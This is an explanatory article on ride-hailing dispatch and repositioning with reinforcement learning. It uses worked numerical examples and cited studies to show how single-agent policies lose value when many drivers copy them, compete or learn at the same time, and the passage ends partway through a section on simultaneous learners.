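# Why single-agent learned policies fail among many agents and changing conditions: the case of ride-hailing dispatch

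## The dispatch problem and what a single-agent policy assumes

In ride-hailing, passengers request trips through a phone app, and a company such as DiDi, Uber or Lyft (the platform) finds them drivers. Throughout the day, the platform assigns ride requests to drivers or vehicles (dispatch) and sends idle vehicles to other areas before they have requests (repositioning). *A review on reinforcement learning methods for mobility on demand systems* (Chouaki, Hörl and Puchinger, 2025) treats these as the two main tasks in running any on-demand fleet. It describes a growing body of work that handles both with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error from a reward signal.

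Much of that work trains a single-agent policy, which is a rule for acting learned as if everything outside the learner, including other drivers and rival companies, were a fixed environment. In real markets, thousands of drivers act at once, some of them on the same advice. Rivals change their prices, and a concert can take up all the free cars in a district within ten minutes. Under such conditions, a policy learned for a fixed world may stop being useful, or it may still work surprisingly well. The outcome depends partly on what "single-agent" means in a given paper, and the term has at least three meanings in the literature.

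### How a platform dispatches

*Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022) describes the usual cycle. A passenger enters a trip and the platform quotes a price. If the passenger accepts, the request joins a pool. Typically the platform collects requests and free drivers over a short, fixed window and then matches them as a batch, with at most one driver per request. Some passengers cancel, either before a match or while the car is on its way. A driver who completes the trip collects the fare and becomes free again, usually somewhere else in the city. She then waits or drives to an area where she expects better chances. The platform may recommend a destination, but a human driver can ignore it.

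Every trip moves a driver, so the best assignment for the current batch can be a poor one for the evening as a whole. A long ride to a quiet suburb earns a good fare but takes a car out of the centre just as demand there picks up. Passengers also give up far sooner than drivers do, so having a car in the wrong place often means losing a request, not just serving it late. Qin and colleagues cite a figure that ride-hailing vehicles in one large city are vacant up to 41% of the time. Forward-looking dispatch and repositioning are meant to reduce this vacant time.

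### One driver as a Markov decision process

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. $P$ and $R$ never change, and they depend only on the state and the learner's own action.

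A policy $\pi$ maps what the agent observes to what it does. Its value function is the total future reward to expect from a state under that policy:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \;\text{ starting from } s\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the agent collects at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$.

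The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$ and the policy governs everything after it.

*Optimal Passenger-Seeking Policies on E-hailing Platforms* (Shou, Di and colleagues, 2019) includes an example small enough to work by hand. The city is a three-by-three grid of cells. A state consists of the driver's cell, the time, and whether she already has her next order. In five sample trajectories, an idle driver moves from cell 0 to cell 1, and the platform matches her with a passenger there in four of them, so the match probability is 80%. Half of those passengers are waiting in cell 2, and all of the cell 2 passengers want to go to cell 8. The action "go to cell 1" therefore leads to a trip from cell 2 to cell 8 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 40%. Another 40% of cases lead to trips that start in cell 1, and in the remaining 20% the driver uses fuel without getting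 a match.

Shou and colleagues leave the fares as symbols, so the amounts below are invented. Suppose a matched driver nets 12 yuan from the trip and ends up in a cell from which she can expect to earn another 8 before her shift ends. An unmatched driver pays 1 yuan for fuel and ends up in a cell worth 10. Without discounting, going to cell 1 is worth 0.8 × (12 + 8) + 0.2 × (−1 + 10) = 17.8 yuan. If staying in cell 0 is worth 14, she should go to cell 1.

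In practice nobody hands the learner these probabilities. Q-learning estimates action values from experience instead, by moving the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new outcome:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The estimate starts at 15, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The driver goes to cell 1 and finds nobody, so the outcome is −1 + 10 = 9 and the estimate drops to 14.4. The next time, she finds a passenger, so the outcome is 20 and the estimate rises to 14.96. With enough repetitions and a suitably shrinking $\alpha$, it settles at 17.8. Zhang and colleagues note that Q-learning provably converges when states and actions are finite and the step sizes meet certain conditions. The proof also requires the transition probabilities and rewards to stay fixed. The 80% chance of finding a passenger in the example depends partly on how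 many other drivers were around, even though the example doesn't include them explicitly.

### Two drivers as a Markov game

Suppose a second idle driver in cell 0 gets the same advice, and each driver's chance of a match falls to 40% if both go to cell 1. With every other number unchanged, going is now worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 9 = 13.4 yuan to each of them, which is less than staying.

| Choice of the two drivers | Value to each (yuan) | Total |
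|---|---|---|
| Both go to cell 1 | 13.4 and 13.4 | 26.8 |
| One goes, one stays | 17.8 and 14 | 31.8 |
| Both stay in cell 0 | 14 and 14 | 28 |

A Markov game models this situation. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the list of all agents' actions. Agent $i$'s value therefore depends on its own policy $\pi^i$ and on the other agents' policies, written $\pi^{-i}$, so a driver's best policy is undefined until the other policies are specified.

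The usual replacement for a best policy is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone:

$$V^i(s;\hat\pi)=\max_{\pi^i}\,V^i(s;\pi^i,\hat\pi^{-i})\quad\text{in every state } s\text{, for every agent } i$$

The hat marks the equilibrium policies, and the maximum runs over every policy that agent $i$ could follow while the others keep to theirs.

One driver going and one staying is an equilibrium here, because the driver who goes would fall from 17.8 to 14 by staying, and the driver who stays would fall from 14 to 13.4 by going. This outcome also gives the highest total, but only because of the numbers in this example. Qin and colleagues point out, for drivers choosing routes, that an equilibrium among self-interested agents may be worse for the system than a coordinated plan.

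### Three meanings of "single-agent"

In the narrowest use, the agent is one driver. Shou and colleagues scaled their model up to Beijing, with 6,421 hexagonal cells, a three-hour morning peak in one-minute steps, and the recorded movements of 44,160 DiDi drivers over three days. Other drivers enter the basic model only through match probabilities estimated from those records, so the model assumes they behave as they did in the data, whatever this driver does. In simulation, a driver following the resulting policy earned 0.67 yuan per minute, 17.5% more than the 0.57 earned under a rule that heads for nearby high-demand cells. But the simulator ran one car at a time and drew passengers from the same estimated probabilities that had produced the policy. The 17.5% is therefore roughly the gain for the first driver to adopt the policy, and Shou and colleagues acknowledge that it works when only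 one driver follows it.

A common variant pools every driver's experience, trains one value function on it and applies the result to all drivers. Qin and colleagues call this a single-agent approach too. The idea has some basis, since the platform's total reward is the sum of its drivers' rewards. But it is an approximation, because all drivers share one function and training ignores how they interact. Platforms usually compensate partly for this with a matching step that uses the learned values and prevents two drivers from getting the same request.

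The agent can also be a whole platform, with its rivals as part of the environment. Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, observe that most learning research on autonomous fleets assumes a single operator. A single-operator policy takes the demand that reaches the platform as given, so a rival's price cut appears as an unexplained drop in requests. Toft and colleagues let two operators learn prices and repositioning at the same time, on taxi data from three American cities. Each operator sees the other's prices but not its demand or vehicles. The best combined profit of the two was 15.2% below a monopolist's in San Francisco, 7.1% below in Washington, and about level in southern Manhattan. These gaps measure how competition affects profits, but not how a monopolist's policy would perform if a rival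 entered, because Toft and colleagues trained every policy in the kind of market in which they tested it.

Dispatch can become computationally hard when rivals are no longer assumed to be passive. Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games*, study an incumbent that positions its fleet first and a competitor that then reacts. Even deciding whether the incumbent can secure a strictly positive payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

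Elsewhere, "single-agent" refers to one central controller for an entire fleet. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ride-Hailing* (Feng, Gluzman and Dai, 2020) uses a planner that, at fixed intervals, matches each available car to a request, relocates it or tells it to stay. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (Tresca, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) also starts from one fully observed MDP. The learner chooses the joint action of the fleet, so no vehicle in it acts as a separate agent. This assumes that the controller sees the whole state and that the vehicles obey it, and the second assumption is more likely to hold for robotaxis than for human drivers. Passengers, traffic and rival companies are still treated as part of a fixed environment.

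Theory supports this version. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary Q-learning applies when all agents share one reward and act as one coordinated decision-maker. The difficulty is the number of joint actions, which is $7^{1000}$ for a thousand idle cars that can each stay or enter one of six neighbouring cells. Feng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by breaking each fleet-wide decision into a sequence of single-car decisions.

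Papers use "single-agent" and "multi-agent" inconsistently, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a paper models. *Optimising Stochastic Routing for Taxi Fleets with Model Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formulates a single-agent MDP by assuming that every taxi follows the same randomized policy, which is roughly the opposite of Shou and colleagues' lone driver. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) divides the field into global controllers and vehicles that act as independent agents on local information, and uses "multi-agent" only for the second group. *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026), a simulator for comparing dispatch methods, models every vehicle as an agent, but all of them see the full state and serve the platform's objective, so the problem is a central controller's despite the multi-agent name.

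### Four sources of change

The conditions in which a policy is used can differ from those in which it was trained for several reasons. They are worth distinguishing because they require different remedies.

A single-agent policy can fail when other drivers use copies of it. In the two-driver example, nobody learns and demand stays the same, but the match probability halves because a second driver follows the same advice. Qin and colleagues describe a similar problem in repositioning, where two idle vehicles, each choosing alone, head for the same busy area and leave requests in another area unserved. Once everyone has adopted the policy, conditions can be steady again, but they differ from those in the training data.

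Other agents that learn are a harder case, because the environment keeps changing as long as they keep learning. Each driver or platform revises its policy in response to the others' revisions, so last week's estimates average over behaviour that has since disappeared. Zhang and colleagues report that independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of a fixed environment, may fail to converge in theory but often performs acceptably in practice.

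Demand and traffic also shift for outside reasons, and these shifts cause trouble when the policy's state does not capture them. A city's daily rhythm can be captured by putting the time of day into the state, as Shou and colleagues do, so that eight o'clock can have its own values. For changes that the state misses, Qin and colleagues mention concerts, sports matches and accidents that block a road, and they add that platforms generally leave a deployed value function unchanged until the next deployment. A rival's irregular price changes have much the same effect on a platform that does not model them. *Order Acquisition Under Competitive Pressure* (2025) designs a coupon policy for that problem, for apps that list several ride services side by side. Simulators can omit this kind of change. In RideGym, only the arrival of new orders is random, and there is no congestion.

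Finally, the platform itself affects where drivers are. A new dispatch policy sends cars to different destinations, so an hour later the free cars are in different places, even if one controller runs the whole fleet and nobody else learns anything. Values estimated from the old policy's records describe the old distribution of cars. Fares also change which trips passengers request and, over time, where and how long drivers work. A model can include these responses in its transition rule, but they do harm when the records or the simulator leave them out.

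A single driver's policy can fail in all four ways. Central control of a fleet that follows instructions deals with copying and with learning among the fleet's own vehicles, but not with a rival's learning, a blocked road or an inaccurate model of the controller's own effects.

### What it means for a policy to break

Saying that a policy "breaks" can mean that it earns less than it did in training, less than a simple baseline, or less than the best coordinated outcome. In the two-driver example, all three are true. The training result was 17.8 yuan per driver, but each driver earns 13.4 in deployment, a quarter less. Each would have earned 14 by never moving. Together they earn 26.8 yuan, while coordinated drivers would earn 31.8.

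If two drivers in cell 1 each had a 60% chance of a match instead, going would be worth 15.6 yuan to each. That is well short of the 17.8 in training, but it beats staying put, and the pair's total of 31.2 almost equals the coordinated 31.8. The drop from training alone would make the policy look broken, even though comparing it with the alternatives supports keeping it.

Published results split in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a single-agent bidding policy in Alibaba's advertising auctions that did well for ten advertisers with no keywords in common, but showed a smaller gain once a thousand advertisers competed. The smaller gain means the policy did worse than it had with ten advertisers, not that it did worse than the old bidding rule. Chouaki and colleagues describe a 2017 repositioning experiment by Wen, Zhao and Jaillet in which each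 vehicle chose its moves by deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network as the value estimate), in fleets of 20, 125 and 810. Even with hundreds of vehicles acting at once, the learned policy beat both a simple rule that follows expected demand and no repositioning at all, but it lost to an optimization over the whole fleet.

The value of a measured gain also depends on the baseline. At DiDi the reliably measured gains from learned dispatch are on the order of a percent, according to the economics survey, because the existing matcher was already strong. A large gain over a weak rule may be worth less than that. The policies must also be compared under the same conditions. In Toft and colleagues' two-operator Washington market, with prices fixed, learned repositioning earned a combined 15,620 dollars, while spreading idle vehicles evenly earned 15,114. When the learned policies controlled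 prices as well as repositioning, they earned only 13,461, because the operators were then exposed to a price war that fixed prices had prevented.

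## When every driver follows the same policy

As the two-driver example showed, a fixed policy can lose value simply because more drivers use it. A larger example separates that loss from the loss caused by selfishness. Suppose ten idle drivers can each go to one of two zones. Zone A will soon have six ride requests worth 10 each, and zone B will have four worth 8 each. Each driver can serve one request. If a zone has more drivers than requests, the platform assigns the requests to drivers at random, and the drivers without one earn nothing.

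Suppose ten drivers can each go to area A, where six passengers will each pay 10, or area B, where four will each pay 8. One driver alone should go to A, because the fare is higher. If all ten follow that policy, six of them find a passenger and the group earns 60, or 6 each on average, while nobody serves the four passengers in B. With six drivers in A and four in B, the group would earn 92.

Self-interested drivers who take each other into account do much better than the copies. With seven drivers in A and three in B, a driver in A can expect 60/7, or about 8.57, and a driver in B gets 8. A driver who moved from B to A would expect 60/8 = 7.5, and one who moved from A to B would get 8, so nobody gains by switching. At this equilibrium the drivers earn 84 in total, which is 8 less than the best split, while the copies earn 32 less than the best split.

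The two losses also develop differently as the number of drivers grows:

| Drivers | All go to A | Selfish equilibrium | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| 8 | 60 | 68 | 76 |
| 9 | 60 | 76 | 84 |
| 10 | 60 | 84 | 92 |
| 11 | 60 | 92 | 92 |

With up to six drivers, the lone driver's policy is also the best policy for the group. Beyond six, each additional driver who follows it adds nothing, and the loss grows by 8 per driver until the group is large enough that it could serve every request in B. The loss from selfishness stays at 8 and disappears with the eleventh driver, because A is then crowded enough that four drivers stay in B.

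Sharing a policy causes trouble when it makes all the drivers act alike, which it need not do. If each of the ten drivers independently goes to A with probability 60% and to B otherwise, they earn about 81 on average. This is close to what they earn at the selfish equilibrium, even though no driver knows what the others are doing.

### A lone taxi's policy on real streets

O'Keeffe, Santi and colleagues (2019), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Minimize Taxi Idle Times*, studied the same problem on street maps. In their model, an empty taxi drives from one intersection to the next in one time step, which stands for about ten seconds. At intersection $i$, a passenger appears in each step with a fixed probability $p_i$ and is gone a step later. The expected search time $x_i$ of a taxi that starts at $i$ then satisfies

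$$x_i=1+(1-p_i)\,\min_{j\in N(i)}x_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of intersections the taxi can reach next. The search takes at least one step. With probability $1-p_i$ that step finds nobody, and the taxi continues from the neighbouring intersection with the shortest expected search. The unknown times appear on both sides of the equation, so O'Keeffe and colleagues start from arbitrary values, compute new ones from the right-hand side, and repeat this until the values stop changing. The resulting policy always moves the taxi to the neighbour with the lowest $x_j$.

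Suppose one neighbouring intersection offers a 30% chance of a passenger but leads into quiet streets, where the best remaining search takes 8 steps. Another offers a 20% chance, but the best remaining search from there takes 3 steps. The expected times are 1 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.6 steps and 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 steps, so the policy chooses the second intersection. A greedy taxi, which always heads for the highest immediate probability, would choose the first. The policy is optimal only for finding the next passenger, although O'Keeffe and colleagues call it optimal for a single taxi, because the recursion stops at the pickup and does not account for where the trip will end.

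O'Keeffe and colleagues tested the policy on four street networks. One was a toy grid of 25 intersections with random pickup probabilities. The others were parts of Manhattan, San Francisco and Singapore, each with fewer than 1,000 intersections, because training on the full networks required too much computation. For these three, the researchers estimated the pickup probabilities from one day of recorded taxi trips per city. On all four networks, a lone taxi that followed the policy had much shorter idle times than a greedy taxi or one that turned at random.

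They then filled the streets with taxis and tracked the mean idle time as the number of taxis per intersection rose. In one population every taxi followed the lone-taxi policy. Others were all greedy, all random, or an equal mix of the three. At low density the lone-taxi policy still gave short idle times, since two taxis rarely met. At high density the outcome depended on the network:

- On the grid, taxis with the lone-taxi policy did worse than taxis that turned at random, and so did greedy taxis.
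- In Singapore, the lone-taxi policy stayed the best at every density.
- In Manhattan and San Francisco, all the populations levelled off at long idle times.

The grid result resembles the ten-driver example, probably because the policy contains no randomness. Two empty taxis that meet at an intersection take the same turn and stay together until one finds a passenger. Because the map is finite, any taxi that stays empty also ends up circling a closed loop. With only 25 intersections, a large fleet quickly overcrowds that loop, whereas random turns spread the taxis over the whole grid.

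Manhattan and San Francisco are weaker evidence about the effect of drivers copying one policy. When taxis far outnumber passengers, most taxis are idle under any policy, because choosing a different route does not create passengers. The lone-taxi policy lost its advantage in both places, but random driving did not keep most taxis busy either.

Each data point comes from one simulated day of 8,640 steps. It averages over many taxis, but they all faced the same random sequence of passengers, and there is no measure of how much the result would vary between runs. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any small gap between two curves or the exact density at which they cross.

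O'Keeffe and colleagues also put one learning taxi among taxis that followed the lone-taxi policy, at a density of two taxis per intersection. The learner had clearly shorter idle times than the others on all four networks. On the grid and in Manhattan and San Francisco, it spent much of its time at a few intersections where passengers were not especially common but other taxis seldom went. Avoiding the other drivers also helps in the ten-driver example, where, if nine drivers are in A, the tenth can expect 6 by joining them and 8 by going to B. In Singapore, the learner instead concentrated on a few popular intersections. This is consistent with the lone-taxi policy still working well there, but O'Keeffe and colleagues don't explain the difference.

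The learner used a single-agent algorithm, and it succeeded because the other taxis never changed their behaviour. It had also trained among those taxis, whereas the lone-taxi policy was computed for streets without them. But the learner's advantage would shrink if others imitated it. In the ten-driver example, three drivers can gain by leaving A one after another, but a fourth would lose by leaving.

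### Why sharing the reward is not enough

One remedy is to account for crowding in each driver's reward. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Collaborative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Fleet Management*, do this in a model of driver repositioning at DiDi. To keep too many drivers from heading for the richest area, they set each driver's reward to the average revenue of all drivers who arrive in the same area at the same time. If two drivers arrive where there is one order worth 10, each receives 5. Lin and colleagues report that the method works well in practice.

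They also give an example in which it fails. Two drivers are in an area where an order worth 10 is about to appear, and an order worth 100 is about to appear in the neighboring area. The best plan is for one driver to stay and the other to go, which earns 110. But if one driver goes, the other can get 50 by following and only 10 by staying, so both go and earn a total of 100.

Averaging makes crowded areas less attractive, but a driver who joins one still receives part of what the others would have earned without her. The second driver adds nothing to the total next door, yet her reward for going there is 50. With two drivers and two areas that have one order each, averaging sends the drivers to different areas only if the smaller order is worth more than half the larger one. Lin and colleagues therefore combine the shared reward with other coordination methods.

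The same thing happens without any designed reward when drivers compete for fares. *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shou and Di, 2020) describes two drivers who can each head for a 7-dollar ride or a 3-dollar ride. If both choose the 7-dollar ride, each has an even chance of getting it, for an expected 3.50 dollars. That is more than 3 dollars, so both go there, and together they earn 7 dollars instead of 10. If the smaller fare were 4 dollars, one of them would take it.

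Because of this competition, Shou and Di call single-agent policies such as the earlier one for Beijing overly optimistic. But the two drivers in their example know about each other and still leave a passenger behind. Better information would not help these drivers, so Shou and Di change what drivers are paid.

### Congestion games and the price of anarchy

All of these examples are congestion games, in which each player chooses among resources such as roads or zones, and the payoff from a resource depends on how many players choose it. In 1973, the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every such game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

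The ten-driver example shows how selfish players can get there. Starting with all ten in A, one driver moves to B and raises her expected earnings from 6 to 8. A second driver then goes from 6.67 to 8, and a third from 7.5 to 8. A fourth would drop from 8.57 to 8, so she stays. Every congestion game has a quantity, called the potential, that rises by exactly the mover's gain whenever one player moves. With finitely many arrangements, the potential can't rise forever, so selfish moves made one at a time must end. In this example, three such moves recover 24 of the 32 that copying lost. A fourth would recover the remaining 8, but the driver who moved would lose 0.57.

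The price of anarchy measures the loss that remains:

$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{\text{best attainable total reward}}{\text{total reward in the worst equilibrium}}$$

For a whole class of games, the price of anarchy is the largest value this ratio can take. It is 92/84 (about 1.10) in the ten-driver example, 1.10 in Lin and colleagues' example, and 10/7 (about 1.43) in Shou and Di's. The ratio for the ten copies, 92/60 (about 1.53), is not a price of anarchy because ten drivers in A are not in equilibrium.

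*Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2020) proves that the price of anarchy in ride-hailing is 2 if all drivers are identical. Its model treats drivers as a continuous mass that keeps circulating through a city, and drivers queue wherever they outnumber passengers. In one example, passengers appear at a rate of one per time unit in each of two outer regions, all travelling to the centre. The trip takes one time unit each way. A ride pays 2 from the first region and 1 from the second.

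With up to two units of drivers, everyone serves the first region without waiting, which is also the best plan. Between two and four units, the extra drivers queue in the first region because it pays better than the second even after the wait, so passengers in the second region get no service. At four units, the drivers earn 2 per time unit in total when they could earn 3. Beyond that, additional drivers serve the second region, and at six units the total reaches 3, so selfish choices no longer reduce the total. As in the ten-driver table, the loss occurs only in the middle range.

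The proof also gives a more precise bound. If $d$ is the number of drivers and $d_{\text{active}}$ is the number who are on the move at any time instead of queueing, then

$$\frac{\text{best total}}{\text{equilibrium total}}\le 2-\frac{d_{\text{active}}}{d}$$

The right-hand side is 1 plus the share of drivers queueing. At four units in the example, half of the drivers are queueing, so the bound is 1.5, which equals the loss. The ratio approaches 2 when nearly everyone queues for a rare and very valuable ride while ordinary work goes undone. If drivers differ in what they can earn, no finite bound holds.

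The bound covers selfish equilibria, but not copies of one policy. Suppose a hundred zones have one ride each, worth 10 in one zone and 9.9 in each of the others. A hundred drivers who all follow the lone driver's policy go to the zone with the best ride and earn 10 between them. A hundred selfish drivers who took each other into account would spread out, one to a zone, and earn 990.1, the best possible total. As the number of zones and drivers grows, the loss from copying grows without limit, while selfish drivers still earn the best possible total.

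Later work supports the view that selfish repositioning often does limited damage. *On the Relocation Game of Ride-Hailing Platforms with Non-Atomic Drivers* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proves that when drivers choose where to relocate, the outcome is within constant factors of the best for the system. The journal version, *Efficiency and Interventions of Strategic Driver Relocation for Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), finds that relocation subsidies can at most double the platform's profit, and that a platform has no reason to pay them when the numbers of drivers and requests are far enough apart or when its commission is low. The first condition matches the ten-driver table, where selfishness does no damage with six drivers or with eleven.

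These results depend on how the platform matches drivers with passengers. Courcoubetis and Dimakis assume that drivers pick up passengers only in their own region. Under that assumption, total earnings are the same in every equilibrium. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) uses a mean field game, a model in which each of very many drivers responds to the overall distribution of the others. The model includes the platform's dispatch rule and passengers who give up waiting, and it has several equilibria. In some of them, drivers spend their time chasing distant requests and the system performs poorly. The paper proposes changing the distance over which the platform matches drivers, depending on how many are available.

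An equilibrium policy can also be tested at city scale. In *Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations*, Ahmed, Varakantham and Cheng (2012) modelled about 8,000 Singapore taxis in 79 zones. They first used location records to estimate how far drivers reason about one another. A level 0 driver doesn't reason about the others, and a level 1 driver responds to level 0 drivers. The estimated average level was between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the settings, so real drivers seem to allow for competition, but only a little.

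In simulation, a fleet that followed equilibrium policies earned more on average than a fleet modeled on the records, and it left fewer passengers without a taxi. In mixed fleets, the equilibrium drivers outperformed the rest whether they made up 20% or 80% of the fleet. Unlike the lone taxi's policy on O'Keeffe and colleagues' grid, the equilibrium policies kept their advantage as more drivers adopted them.

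### Advice that reaches many drivers

How much real drivers act alike depends partly on how platforms advise them. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes the maps that Uber and Lyft show drivers to mark areas with extra pay. Lyft recalculates its incentives every two minutes. Since drivers can ignore the map, Xu and colleagues predict what share of nearby drivers each bonus will attract and set the bonus according to the extra matches those drivers would make possible. They conclude that a local shortage of drivers does not by itself justify a bonus, partly because the platform also pays drivers who would have found a passenger anyway.

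In the ten-driver example, a bonus of just over 0.57 for each driver in B would produce the best split. The platform would pay about 2.30 in bonuses to gain 8, and most of the bonus money would go to the three drivers who were already going to B.

Haferkamp, Ulmer and Ehmke (2024), in *Heatmap-Based Decision Support for Repositioning in Ride-Sharing Systems*, propose maps that show each driver her own earning opportunities. Each map combines expected demand with the driver's location and with where the rest of the fleet is now and will soon be. An area that already has enough cars on the way then looks less promising, even if many passengers are about to appear there.

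Human drivers often don't follow the platform's advice, which limits how far they all act on the same policy, but they can copy each other instead. *Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a large Asian platform introduced location recommendations, drivers were less likely to follow one that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. This makes drivers less likely to leave a crowded area when the platform tries to send some of them elsewhere. Deviations may be useful, however, if drivers make them more independently. In Wang and colleagues' numerical examples, a suitable amount of randomness in drivers' choices improved the platform's results.

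The closest recent test of a fleet in which every driver follows the same policy found little crowding. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan for one day, with the same large language model making every driver's decisions. Each driver tried to maximize its own income and could see its location, recent demand and how many drivers had been idle in each zone. In some runs the drivers could also read the platform's rules in plain language, as a European Union directive requires.

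Wang and Fielbaum measured herding among drivers deciding in the same zone at the same time. Their index is the share who made the same move minus the share expected if each had chosen independently. Over the whole day, it was only about 0.02 without the rules and 0.04 to 0.05 with them. Around eight in the evening, it was 0.09 without the rules and 0.19 to 0.23 with them. Part of the evening rise occurs because the index increases whenever drivers move more than their daily average.

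The most synchronized case was also the most profitable for the platform. In this case, the drivers knew the rules and the platform used a demand forecast to decide where to offer them paid moves. Driver income, platform profit and the share of requests served were all about 10–12% higher than with a fleet that obeyed every instruction.

Severe crowding is less likely in the simulation than in the ten-driver example. The simulated drivers were in different places and saw how many competitors each zone had, so one policy could produce different moves. They also moved on their own initiative only about eight times a day, compared with some 60 passenger trips. The risk may be greater when the platform reacts to lost requests instead of using a forecast. It then sends one paid driver for each request it has just lost, without counting drivers already heading to the zone unpaid. If many drivers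 respond to the same shortage, the platform could pay for cars the zone no longer needs, but Wang and Fielbaum's data don't show whether that happened.

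## Agents that learn at the same time

The ten drivers in the two-zone example reached an equilibrium because they moved one at a time while the others stayed put. Learning agents usually revise their policies simultaneously. Their policies sometimes settle anyway, but they can also cycle indefinitely or settle on a poor outcome.

### The environment one agent faces

In a Markov game, the next state depends on everyone's actions. An agent that runs a single-agent algorithm keeps track only of its own, so it experiences an average over whatever the others do. After $k$ rounds of learning, agent $i$ faces the transition rule

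$$P^i_k(s'|s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}_k(a^{-i}|s)\;P(s'|s,a^i,a^{-i})$$

where $a^{-i}$ is the list of the other agents' actions. The rule $P$ on the right belongs to the game and never changes. The weights $\pi^{-i}_k$ are the other agents' current policies, and they change whenever one of those agents updates. The agent's expected reward is an average of the same kind, so it shifts too.

In the two-driver example, suppose the other driver heads for cell 1 with probability $q$. The first driver's chance of a match there is then $0.8-0.4q$, and going is worth $17.8-4.4q$ yuan. If $q$ is 20%, going is worth 16.92 yuan, more than the 14 she gets by staying. If the other driver learns to go 90% of the time, the value of going drops to 13.84 and staying is better, even though the streets, passengers and fares haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin,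 Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes non-stationarity by this symptom, that an agent's expected return changes although its own policy has not.

If the others stop learning, $q$ stays constant. The formula then gives a fixed transition rule, provided their choices depend only on a state the learner can also see. This is why the only learning taxi in O'Keeffe and colleagues' simulations could do well with a single-agent algorithm on streets full of other taxis.

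### What the convergence proof loses

The proof that Q-learning converges rests on an operation $T$ that takes a table of action values and returns an improved one:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, applying $T$ to any two tables reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Applying $T$ repeatedly therefore brings every starting table toward the same table $Q^*$, which contains the optimal values. Q-learning cannot compute $T$ because it doesn't know $P$, but each observed outcome gives it a noisy sample of $TQ$. If the step size $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the noise averages out and the estimates converge to $Q^*$.

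In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) write the same equation for one agent among several, and the other agents' policies appear in it. Because those agents are also learning, the operation $T_k$ is different in every round. Each $T_k$ still moves the estimates towards its own end point $Q^*_k$, but that end point may have moved by the next round, so the proof no longer has a fixed end point.

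A short calculation shows how far behind the estimates can fall. Ignore the noise, and suppose every action value gets an update in each round. An update then leaves at most a fraction $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$ of the largest error. If the other agents' learning moves the true values by up to $\delta$ per round, the error can settle at

$$\frac{\delta}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a drift of 0.05 yuan per round, the error comes to 5 yuan. In the two-driver example, when the other driver stays home, going and staying differ by 3.8 yuan, so a 5-yuan error could reverse the choice.

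A larger step size reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. The proof requires a step size that shrinks towards zero, so the agent responds less and less to changes in the other agents' policies. This does not prove that independent learning fails, because if those policies settle quickly enough, $\delta$ goes to zero and the estimates can catch up.

### Ten drivers who follow yesterday's earnings

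Ten drivers can also keep each other from settling on a zone. Zone A again has six requests worth 10 each, and zone B has four worth 8 each. Every evening, each driver compares her average earnings with what she would have earned if she alone had switched zones, and the next day she goes to the zone with the higher figure.

| Day | All ten go to | Total earned | Average per driver | A lone driver in the other zone |
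|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | 6.00 | 8 |
| 2 | B | 32 | 3.20 | 10 |
| 3 | A | 60 | 6.00 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 32 | 3.20 | 10 |

This goes on forever. Together the drivers average 46 a day, half of the 92 that the best split would bring. They would earn more if they learned nothing and all went to A every day. Every comparison in the last column is correct for one driver but becomes wrong because ten drivers act on it at once.

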